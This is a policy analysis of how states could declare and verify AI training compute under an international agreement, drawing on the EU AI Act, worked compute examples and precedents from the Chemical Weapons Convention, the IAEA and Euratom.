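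Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models below the systemic-risk level. The documentation covers the model's design and size, its training methods, the type and origin of its data, and the compute, time and energy used to build it. The standard list of contents does not include training code. The AI Office receives the documentation only if it asks. For the largest models, the documentation also includes safety evaluations, and the provider must report serious incidents.

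Other readers get less information. Companies that build products on a model are told what it can do and how to integrate it. The public receives a summary of the training content, and the European Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August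 2027 to comply.

This sequence could suit an international commission too. The commission would receive a short notice for every large model, ask for the full file only when it had a reason, and ask for the code only as a last step. The weakness is that this approach relies on the company to keep an honest file in the meantime.

The Act also limits what officials may do with the records. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and request only data strictly necessary for their task. They must keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A similar clause in an AI agreement could let the EU contribute data without giving every party access to the full file.

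The EU can make foreign companies report because they want to sell there. A developer can avoid these reporting duties by keeping a model off the EU market, and the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty between rival states would need to cover both kinds of AI.

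## Matching the level of detail to the rule being checked

How much detail a declaration needs depends on the rule it is meant to check. If two states agree that neither will own more than a million advanced AI chips, each can declare how many it has, and the other can compare that number with what it knows about chip sales, power supply and large buildings. If they agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a national total is almost useless, because many different sets of runs could add up to the same total.

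*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud providers, distinguishes computational power from compute. Computational power is the capacity a customer has at a given moment, and a cap on capacity limits this quantity. Compute is the work the customer has done over a period, which matters for a limit on training runs. A company can stay within a cap on capacity and still use its chips for a forbidden run, so a drafter has to decide early which of the two the agreement limits.

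### An invented country

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 AI chips, divided equally among 50 data centres. The country is invented, but its chips have a realistic maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. Developers keep them busy all year at 40% utilisation. In a year of about 31.5 million seconds, the country performs

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP

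Each site has 20,000 chips and contributes about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The example run of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the first section would occupy one whole site for 60 days.

If the agreement caps the country at 1,000,000 chips, the other parties have a fair chance of checking its declaration from outside. Each chip needs about a kilowatt of power, so the declared chips need about 1,000 megawatts. A secret reserve of 200,000 chips would need another 200 megawatts, and somebody would have had to make and sell them. The other parties might overlook a reserve of 20,000, but that would exceed the cap by only 2%.

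Suppose the agreement instead limits each run to 10^26 FLOP. The country's total could consist of 126 runs exactly at the limit, 12,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP, or one forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP and thousands of small ones. Much of it might not be training at all, since companies also use their chips for inference (running finished models for users). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers it likely that leading AI companies track their compute meticulously, because they have to manage costs and plan new capacity. It identifies sorting that compute by use as the main difficulty. A government that certified a total for training alone would have to do this sorting, and other governments would have to trust its labels.

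### What each level of detail adds

| Level | What the country would declare | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 1,000,000 chips and 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP | A figure to compare with a cap on chips or yearly compute |
| Totals by size of run | The number of runs in each size band | An explicit claim that no run exceeded the limit |
| Sites | 50 entries, each with a location and number of chips | Places to visit and to look for on satellite images |
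| Companies | The compute each developer used at each site | A way to add up work that one developer divided among sites |
| Runs | The site, dates, chips and FLOP of each run | A figure to compare directly with a limit on single runs |
| Raw logs | Chip counts over time, speeds, crashes and restarts | Evidence for the FLOP figure itself |

Totals by run size commit the government to a more specific claim, though they give the other parties no new way to check it. If a run of 10^27 FLOP later came to light, a government that had declared only a national total could reply that the total included it, but one that had declared no runs above 10^26 FLOP would have made a false statement.

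The company level matters because a developer can rent chips from several firms. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, warn that a determined developer could split its training among cloud providers to escape notice. The audits in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have each provider add up a customer's jobs, compare the total with the chip-hours billed, and report the result twice a year. Bills are useful evidence because a provider normally wants to charge for every hour, but they are weaker evidence if the developer owns the data centre. Someone must still combine the providers' reports, so a developer needs the same name or code number in all of them.

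The commission can also compare a list of runs with the site's capacity, because two runs cannot have the full use of the same chips at once. If a site's declared runs add up to more chip-hours than the site has, at least one entry is wrong. If they add up to much less, the commission can ask what the other chips were doing.

Few agreements would need every log from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues consider individual logs unwieldy at that scale. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time. A declaration could include these figures for each run instead of the full log.

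### How large an error can hide a run

Suppose the invented country declares a total that is 5% too low. It has left out about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP. The government could produce this error by reporting 38% utilisation instead of 40%, and the other parties would find it hard to tell a lie of that size from a mistake. A 5% error might be tolerable under a cap on yearly compute, but it could conceal six violations of a limit on single runs.

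At one site, the same 5% is about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, or an eighth of a 10^26 FLOP run. To hide the whole run there, the developer would have to leave out about 40% of the site's computation for that year, which would be hard to explain as a rounding error. This is the best numerical argument for site-level declarations.

Defenders of certified totals rightly reply that small errors add up. If every site understates its compute by 5%, the country has again hidden 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute hidden at eight sites is enough for one forbidden run. A list of sites does not reduce the amount a country can hide this way, but it does force the developer to split the run across sites. That helps the commission only if splitting a run is difficult or leaves other traces.

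The list can also help the commission tell lies from mistakes. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true figure. If each of the 50 sites had an independent error of around 5%, most of the errors would cancel, and the typical error in the total would be about 0.7% (5% divided by the square root of 50). That is slightly less than one run of 10^26. A commission with its own estimate for each site would therefore have reason to be suspicious if nearly all the declared figures were low. But this works only if the errors are independent. Developers who all measure utilisation by the same flawed method may all err in the same direction without cheating.

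### How accurately anyone can measure a run

An error of 5% is probably optimistic. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, and they recommend that any rule allow a margin of error. They compare two ways of estimating a run. One is the formula from the first section, based on the chips and their running time. The other starts from the model:

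total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

The two methods usually agree well when the developer discloses all the inputs they require. However, the second method's result also depends on how detailed the calculation is. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula above gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% apart. When analysts had to guess some of the inputs, the estimates from chips and from the model differed by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would therefore treat a mismatch as evidence of a false report only if it was implausibly large, such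 as more than tenfold.

This weakens the case for a bare list of sites. If the commission has to accept a twofold error, a site that performed 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP can declare half of that and hide a full run of 10^26 FLOP. The commission needs better data on each run to narrow the error, and the most useful second estimate requires knowing the model's design and the size of its training dataset. Developers tend to regard those details as more sensitive than figures about their chips.

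Even if an agreement counted every chip as running at full speed, as the New START section suggested, the commission would still have to know which chips worked on which run and for how long.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The commission can check whether the chips had time for undeclared work, rather than whether a declared run is accurate. This method, called compute accounting, compares the work that known chips could have done with the work declared for them. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

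One site in the invented country has about 175 million chip-hours a year. If the commission can match all but 5 million of these to declared work, the unmatched hours would allow about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is far too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP, although 14 such sites together would have enough.

Understated utilisation can also leave room for an undeclared run. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Suppose a developer declares the 60-day example run at 40% utilisation but achieves 50%. The run finishes in 48 days, and the developer can use the other 12 for an undeclared run of about 10^25 FLOP.

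The same paper sets out three ways to deal with this. In one, the commission would assume that the developer worked efficiently, calculate how long the declared run should have taken, and treat any extra time as unexplained. This would catch a developer that secretly achieved 50% utilisation, but an honest developer that achieved only 40% would also appear to have 12 unexplained days. The paper suggests using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilisation and giving less efficient developers technical help to reach it.

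The commission could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the relationship between the two varies with the type of work, the temperature and the wear on the chips. Developers also often have chips repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so the chips perform more operations than the declared run requires. The commission would have to decide how much repetition to allow.

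The third option is to compare a site's power use over time, or the data moving in and out of its chips, with the pattern expected from the declared work. The paper leaves open whether a developer could do its work in fewer chip-hours and still produce the expected pattern. It acknowledges that methods using outside sensors suit situations where a fairly small share of undeclared compute would not be a major concern.

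The commission learns much less from a power meter if it does not know what the site claims to be running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind a single meter as one large training run mixed with many smaller ones, because a data centre rarely does one job at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording coded fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a site, but the operator would then have to show that its declared work matches them. All these measurements are most useful for checking a site's account of its work, which a certified national total does not provide.

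### Spreading a run over many sites

The argument for site-level detail now depends on whether a developer can split a large run across many sites. In the invented country, 5% of the chips at each site is 1,000 chips. If all 50 sites hid that many, the 50,000 hidden chips could together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, as long as the distance between sites did not slow them down.

Chips that train a model together normally exchange data constantly, which is why developers put them in one building with very fast connections. But newer methods let each group of chips work alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of what it has learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes experiments in which these methods kept working when groups temporarily dropped out, and became more effective as models grew. In some settings they outperformed ordinary training.

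The most direct recent evidence is *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which models developers who try to avoid reporting rules by splitting a training run across many small, unregistered sites. It finds that splitting a run makes it more expensive but does not prevent it. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as it would at a single site. The cost rises steeply for larger runs, because the groups of chips produce different results and combining them wastes more of the work.

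Nobody has publicly shown this at the relevant scale. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the limit in the example. Rahman calibrated the main efficiency estimates on much smaller experiments and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP.

But the study's conditions are deliberately difficult, with tiny sites on ordinary internet connections. A government that helped its developers cheat could use large declared data centres with fast links between them. Rahman cites an earlier assessment by Sevilla and Troynikov that a developer could feasibly connect 23 large data centres along 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable for a single run. A drafter should therefore assume that developers can divide a run among declared sites, even if they lose some efficiency.

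Dividing a run requires more chips in total, so it is harder if a register covers most of the country's chips. It also involves more buildings and usually more people, which could leave traces. Rahman considers chip registers, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections among the best countermeasures, and has little faith in monitoring internet traffic because developers can disguise it. Scher and Thiergart warn that even data centres with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

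One partial remedy is to leave a buffer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests setting the thresholds for individual checks at, for example, half the amount that would be a real violation, because several small violations could combine into a large one. In the invented country, the commission would then investigate any gap above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it checked each site separately, it would still miss eight sites hiding 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP each. To catch them, it would have to add up the gaps for each developer, which it can do only if the declaration lists which developer used which site.

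### Why a list permits sampling

A list of sites also lets the commission check a few entries at random, as New START inspectors did with missiles. Suppose that 5 of the 50 entries are false and inspectors visit 10 sites. The chance that they miss all five is

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × … × 36/41 ≈ 0.31

They therefore have about a 69% chance of visiting at least one site with a false entry. More visits help, but a single false entry is much harder to find:

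| Sites inspected | Chance of catching 1 false entry | Chance of catching at least 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 42% |
| 10 | 20% | 69% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they visit the site. That is reasonable for the number of chips in a building, which they can count, but much less certain for a training run that ended months ago, when they may have only the company's files to check. If inspectors recognised a false entry half the time, ten visits would have a 42% chance of catching at least one of the five.

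Sampling therefore works best against large lies at a few sites. If a country hid 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP at five sites, each would have to leave out about half its compute, and a visit might well reveal that. If the country spread the same amount over all 50 sites, every site inspectors visited would have a false entry, but the error would be only 5%, which they would probably accept. A government that can spread its runs would therefore have good reason to do so.

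If a government declares only a total, inspectors have no individual entries to sample. The commission could ask to visit a data centre it had seen on satellite images, and its inspectors could count 20,000 chips there. But they could not tell whether 20,000 was the right number, because the government never gave a figure for that site.

Random checks can also reduce the paperwork companies hand over. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors look at limited samples of chip sales records instead of reviewing them all.

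### Chips and sites that nobody declared

If a government leaves a data centre out of its declaration, the other parties need evidence from outside the declaration to discover the omission, because neither a detailed list of the other 50 data centres nor sampling from that list will reveal it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-class chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. The most distinctive feature of a site that size is its cooling equipment, which would look too large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

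The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis, in which a program that classified buildings found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but sites that a government conceals will be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Lowering the limit on runs from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would leave a gap that no amount of detail about declared sites could fill. An undeclared site with 10,000 of the invented country's chips would perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so it could complete a run of 10^26 in roughly nine and a half months. A site with 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 in the same time. Satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding the larger site if nobody had concealed it, but probably not the smaller one.

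Electricity records have similar limits. A site with 10,000 chips draws 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have steady loads, and the United States alone has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that a government could also hide a data centre's electricity use by placing it inside a power station. They expect energy data to give only a rough estimate of FLOP, which may be good enough to detect only large violations.

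Chip sales are probably the most promising outside evidence, because so few companies make advanced chips and the specialised memory and machines they require. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders. Public sources make it much easier to establish who owns the chips than where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15% of the chips.

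The authors think that further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, as many as the invented country has in total. But if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, this pool would stop growing, and the search for hidden chips would mostly be limited to those made before the agreement began. The first declaration should therefore include a chip register like the one in the treaty drafts, which the other parties could compare with the sales records.

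Customs and financial records can help track chips after the first sale. A sudden rise in chip imports beyond what the declared data centres need would be a reason to ask questions. Wasil and colleagues warn that buyers can use shell companies, and that customs data will miss chips made and used in the same country.

Regulators can also look for undeclared training by testing the finished model. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, so a model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest may have been trained with more. Erben and colleagues list this among the possible checks on both false and missing declarations. It requires access to the model, and it could unfairly raise suspicion about a developer that has found a more efficient training method.

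Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites cannot, including what a data centre is computing. Large AI projects often involve hundreds of employees, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests interviewing some of them privately and asking whether the parts of the declaration they know about are correct. An engineer is unlikely to know whether 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP is the right national total, but may know that a site ran a large training job in March that is missing from the list of runs. More detailed declarations therefore make whistleblowers more useful, unless the government has limited the secret work to a few loyal people.

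## How governments certify company figures and how certified totals go wrong

Most figures in an AI declaration would come from company files, and a government would sign them before they reached the commission. How far other states can rely on the figures depends on what the government does with them before passing them on. The best evidence comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but companies use some of the same chemicals to make flame retardants, fumigants and other ordinary products, so governments must also report on their civilian chemical industries. That makes the Convention a closer precedent for AI than New START, which dealt with weapons that governments owned.

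### Why the Convention asks for totals and sites

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and that companies often produce Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Schedule 2 falls between them. For Schedules 2 and 3, each government sends two sets of data to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention.

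| | National totals | Plant-site declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Production, imports and exports of each chemical; for Schedule 2, also processing and consumption | Owner, location and activities of each site; for Schedule 2, also the amounts of each chemical |
| Trade | The amount traded with each country | For Schedule 2, the site's own sales and transfers |
| Reaches small plants and traders | Yes | No |
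| Deadline | 90 days after the end of the year | The same, with plans for the next year due 60 days before it starts |

The site list gives inspectors addresses to visit. A plant site must be listed if, for example, it makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. But a trading firm that resells the chemical has no plant to list, and some plants are too small to be listed. Their activity is counted only in the national totals, which also let the OPCW compare one country's exports with another's imports. The totals need not include information on individual companies or shipments, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

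Each set of data also limits what a government can claim in the other. If the Schedule 2 plants on a country's list together produced 80 tonnes of a chemical, the government cannot plausibly declare a national total of 70 tonnes. When a government corrects a plant's entry, the OPCW asks it to consider whether the total needs correcting too.

Companies send their data to the national authority, which compiles the declaration, and the OPCW addresses its questions to the government. But its inspectors also check some companies directly, through site visits. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to the OPCW (2025), and reached 18% of the inspectable Schedule 2 sites but only 3% of the inspectable Schedule 3 sites.

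### From company reports to a signed total

A national authority first has to define who must report. Authorities typically err by approaching only the obvious companies, which in the chemical industry are the manufacturers. The threshold for a national total applies to the whole country, so 40 importers who each bring in one tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical together exceed the 30-tonne threshold. India's national authority, the NACWC, has separate categories for plants below the thresholds and for traders that manufacture nothing. If an authority overlooks such firms, the gap usually shows when another country declares a sale that the buyer's government knows nothing about.

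The authority needs reports from both AI developers and data-centre operators, because a developer may train a model on rented chips and the chips' owner may not know what they are computing. A law that applied only to domestic developers would not cover a foreign customer who rented chips in the country. If it applied only to data-centre operators, the authority would receive reports of chip-hours but not of training runs. If the agreement caps yearly compute, small users matter as well. In the invented country of the previous section, exempting 500 companies that each used 2 × 10^24 FLOP would leave 10^27 FLOP, or about 8%, out of the total.

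The authority next has to collect the data, which requires a law that lets it demand them. By late 2022, 158 countries had passed laws to implement the Convention, but only 122 of them had covered all the basic measures. The OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) warns that countries without comprehensive laws are more likely to submit incomplete declarations. Twenty of the 88 states that declared activities for 2023 missed the deadline, ten of them by more than 30 days, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

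Companies also make mistakes when filling in forms. One error listed in the OPCW's checklist is entering 15,000 kilograms as 15,000 tonnes. This is easy to spot for a Schedule 2 chemical, because world trade in all Schedule 2 chemicals is only about 5,000 tonnes a year. Some errors on an AI form would be harder to spot. If one company reported the 16-bit speed of its chips and another reported the 8-bit speed, their figures could differ by a factor of two even though the chips were identical, and neither figure would look absurd.

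The authority should then audit the data it has collected. The OPCW suggests comparing the companies that sent in data with those that applied for import or export licences, ideally before the declaration goes out. If an authority forwards the data unchecked, inspectors find the errors later. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, they recommended that the declaration contain further information. Three more visits, made because of errors in the declarations, were to plants that did not qualify for inspection. In earlier years, inspectors at Schedule 3 plants often found errors in basic facts, such as the owner, the address or the number of plants on the site.

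The obvious way to audit a training run is to compare the developer's report with the data-centre operator's bill. The example run of 20,000 chips for 60 days should appear as 28.8 million chip-hours. If the operator billed for 35 million, the authority has reason to ask about the difference. The bill does not show whether the chips ran at 40% utilisation, so the auditors also need part of the developer's log and enough expertise to read it.

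### Counting each run once

After the audit, the authority has to remove double counting. In the chemical trade, an import is counted twice when both the trader and the factory that bought the chemical from the trader declare it. Two reports of similar amounts from the same country suggest a double count. The OPCW's remedy is to check that each company declared only the trade for which it was legally responsible.

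Rented chips create the same problem. If the developer and the cloud provider both report the example run, a careless official will count its 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP twice. The authority can prevent this by giving the run a code number that both companies must use. It can then take the chip-hours from the provider and the other details of the run from the developer.

Runs abroad are harder to count because two governments are involved. A run appears in both countries' totals if the developer's home country counts everything its companies do and the host country counts everything on its territory. It appears in neither if the home country counts only its own territory and the host counts only its own companies. An agreement could avoid both errors by assigning compute to the country where the chips are. It could also require the host to report how much compute customers from each foreign country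 used, and the home country to report how much its companies rented there, so that the commission has two figures for the same work.

When two companies share a run, the correct figure for each to report depends on the rule. Suppose they split the cost of the example run 60 to 40 and each reports its share. The authority receives entries of about 2.5 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which add up correctly for a cap on national compute. But if the agreement limits single runs to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each entry falls under the limit even though the run exceeds it. If each company instead reports the whole run, the authority can detect the violation, but the national total counts the run twice. One company should therefore report the full run, and the form should list the partners' shares in a separate field.

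The authority can add up the figures only at this point. Runs that cross the end of the year are a common source of error, as are shipments that do so in the chemical trade. If the example run starts on 2 December, half of its compute counts towards each year's national total, but a limit on single runs applies to all of its compute.

The OPCW asks governments to declare quantities of chemicals to three significant figures. Under that rule, the invented country would declare 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP, and the true total could be up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP higher or lower, which is more than the entire example run.

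In the last step, an official signs the total and may vouch for more than the authority knows. The authority could state on the certificate how many companies reported, how many of the reports it audited and how large it thinks the remaining error is. Without this information, readers can't tell a carefully audited total from one that an assistant copied from a few emails. The difference may become clear only after a series of corrections.

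### What happens when two countries report the same trade

Trade figures provide a rare test of certified totals, because two governments independently declare the year's trade in each chemical between their countries. The OPCW counts a mismatch if the two totals differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and one tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals. It also counts a mismatch if one government declares a large enough total and the other declares none.

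The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives the results for 2019. The OPCW published the 2023 results in its report on 2024.

| Year of trade | Transfers above the thresholds | Mismatched | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Governments knew about the problem by 2008, when they agreed on voluntary guidelines that define an import as the physical arrival of a chemical and tell the importing country to name the country that dispatched it. Fifteen years later, most of the larger transfers still didn't match. The OPCW (2025) reported that officials from 16 countries met in Madrid in October 2024 to compare ways of resolving mismatches.

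The OPCW attributes the mismatches to ordinary causes. Some governments lack the laws to collect all the data, and some traders and customs officers don't know that the rules exist. Countries use different definitions of an import, or different rules for mixtures that contain only a little of a listed chemical. Some shipments leave in December and arrive in January. Clerks confuse units, and they mix up similar names, such as North and South Korea or diethyl phosphite and dimethyl phosphite.

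The OPCW sends each government a letter listing its mismatches and recommends an eight-step procedure for resolving them. In one of its examples, country X declares exporting 20 tonnes of a chemical to country Y, but Y declares importing 100 tonnes from X. Y's national authority first checks that the letter reproduces its declaration correctly. It then looks for a pattern in its other mismatches, past and present. If a third country says it sold Y about 80 tonnes and Y has no record of this, Y may have named the wrong seller for part of its imports.

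The authority next searches its own files for typing errors, omissions and double counting, compares them with customs and licensing data, and asks the companies to check their figures. If these checks don't explain the mismatch, it contacts the government of X. Some governments cannot legally share trade data, but even an approximate date or the name of a port can help. If the mismatch remains, the authority tells the OPCW and considers a campaign to find traders who do not know they must report. Finally, it reports the result and corrects its declaration if necessary.

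Y could not carry out most of this procedure with its national total alone, because finding the error requires the company reports or customs entries behind that total. An agreement that accepts certified totals should therefore at least require national authorities to keep the underlying records long enough to trace such errors. A shipment that crossed the end of the year can be recognised only once the second year's mismatches are known, and developers may well delete their training logs before then.

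### Honest errors and hidden violations

The 70% mismatch rate counts transfers, not tonnes, and one wrong country code can create two mismatches, so the rate does not show that 70% of the chemicals have gone missing. It also provides little information about totals for production within a country. The OPCW finds fewer problems with those totals, but this may be partly because no other government declares the same production, so there is no second figure to compare.

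The causes that the OPCW lists would produce many mismatches even if every government obeyed the treaty, so the rate is not evidence of widespread cheating either. But a violation would look much the same. Early in the treaty's life, Tanzman and Kellman (2000) warned in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" if many states sent late or inaccurate declarations.

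This noise makes violations harder to find. Suppose that five of the 567 mismatches concealed violations and the OPCW had the staff to investigate 20 thoroughly. If it chose them at random, it would have about a 16% chance of including at least one of the five. If better forms and clearer definitions reduced the mismatches to 50, including the same five, 20 investigations would have a 93% chance. Investigators would not choose at random, but they would still have to work through many typing errors.

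Schedule 1 chemicals have a far better record. Governments declared 29 transfers of them for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the recipient had reported the transfer. The rules are different, as each government must notify the OPCW of every transfer at least 30 days in advance. The numbers are also small, and people probably take more care with nerve agents than with industrial solvents. Still, the record suggests that two governments agree more easily on a particular shipment than on a sum of shipments. For AI, this favours having the host country and the developer's home country each report a large cross-border run under the same code number before it starts.

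Disagreements over declarations have rarely become formal disputes at the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state ask the OPCW's governing board, the Executive Council, to clarify a doubt about another state. No state had done so by the time of the 2023 review. Governments preferred to consult each other privately. That may be sensible, but it has left governments with bad figures little to fear from the formal procedure.

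### When the government is the one hiding something

The typical errors described so far are those of national authorities that want to get the figures right, which Syria's did not appear to want. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and declared its chemical weapons programme that autumn. OPCW staff soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and in 2014 the organisation set up a team to examine it.

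By late 2022 the team had visited 14 weapons-related sites, some of them several times, and collected 164 samples. Some samples contained signs of chemical warfare agents that Syria had not declared. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more agents and a large number of munitions. Nineteen of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open.

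The declaration concerned a state weapons programme, so it tells us little about how governments handle company data. It does show that a government's signature doesn't guarantee accuracy if the government itself is breaking the rules. The declaration team could test the site entries and take samples, but it could not have tested a certified number of tonnes alone. Even so, Syria withheld a full account for more than ten years, and the OPCW did not consider itself able to obtain one until the government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that two months later, at the new authorities' invitation, its Director-General led a delegation that included members of the declaration team.

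### Two ways to report nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards offer two further models, neither of which relies on a national total alone. In most countries without nuclear weapons, the government reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The standard agreement for these countries, which the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, requires each state to run its own accounting system. The state divides its nuclear facilities into areas and reports changes in each area's stock within 30 days of the end of the month.

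The operator also periodically counts or measures everything in the area. Suppose the books show 500 kilograms of uranium at the start of a period, 100 kilograms arriving and 80 leaving, which should leave 520 kilograms. If the operator finds 518, the state reports two kilograms as "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. Its inspectors can take their own measurements. The agreement requires the agency to make full use of the state's system but also to verify the system's findings.

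In the European Union, nuclear operators report directly to the European Commission under the Euratom Treaty of 1957. They send it descriptions of their installations and accounts of their nuclear material. Commission inspectors may enter the sites, see the data and question staff. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, withdraw financial or technical help, put it under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. For member states without nuclear weapons, the Commission passes accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

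| | Who reports | Level of detail | Who can penalise the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Government | National totals and plant sites | Government |
| IAEA agreement | Government | Areas within each facility | Government |
| Euratom | Operator | Areas within each facility | European Commission |

Direct reporting prevents national governments from altering the figures before the Commission sees them. It works because the member states gave the Commission legal power over their companies, though they still have to help enforce its penalties. They also kept material for defence purposes out of the system. The United States and China are unlikely to give an international commission the power to put one of their AI companies under administration. A small group of allied countries might conceivably agree to something closer to Euratom, and the EU AI Act already has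 developers report to the European Commission.

For the United States and China, the IAEA model is more realistic. Each government would remain responsible for its declaration but would report site by site, and outside inspectors would test the entries. This goes further than certifying a jurisdiction's regulator, because the commission would check the figures as well as the regulator's procedures.

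If two kilograms of uranium seem to be missing, a nuclear operator can weigh the stock again, but nobody can check last month's AI computation unless someone recorded it at the time. An AI authority would therefore need to collect or secure some records during a run, whereas a nuclear inspector can often learn a good deal from a later visit.

### What governments gain from honest and false certificates

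A government has reasons to protect its leading AI company. The company may bring in tax revenue and investment, and the armed forces may want its models. If the company exceeds a limit, the government may prefer understating the training run to punishing the company and admitting the violation to a rival. A certified total makes this fairly easy because, as the previous section showed, a slightly lower utilisation figure could hide several large runs, and few people would need to know.

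A government can also declare work that never took place. If inspectors ask what a site's chips were doing for three weeks, the authority could falsely answer that they were running finished models for customers, which would make the chip-hours balance. The commission could detect the false entry only with other evidence, such as customer bills or the site's network traffic.

In other cases the company deceives the government. A developer might under-report a run to avoid a licence, or describe training as something else. The national authority can demand documents, search offices, compare the company's figures with its tax returns and prosecute managers who lie, powers that no commission is likely to have. Its staff also speak the language and can deal with a suspicious entry in days, without a diplomatic exchange. Defenders of certified totals are right that these advantages make it the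 best first auditor of a private company, as long as it has people who understand the records. The shortage of technical experts in government described in the first section is therefore a serious weakness, because an authority can hardly audit a log that it needs the company to explain.

Better domestic audits help against a dishonest company but not against a dishonest government. Evidence the government does not control, such as foreign sales records or a visit by international inspectors, can help against both. Drafters cannot know in advance which kind of deception will occur, so it is sensible to use the national authority's powers without making its signature the only evidence.

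Some modest rules would improve the incentives. The certifying office could be separate from the ministry that promotes the AI industry. A senior manager at each company could sign its report and be criminally liable for deliberate falsehoods. A government official could sign for the audit and for adding up the figures. These signatures would make it clearer, after an error, whether the company had lied or the government had failed to check.

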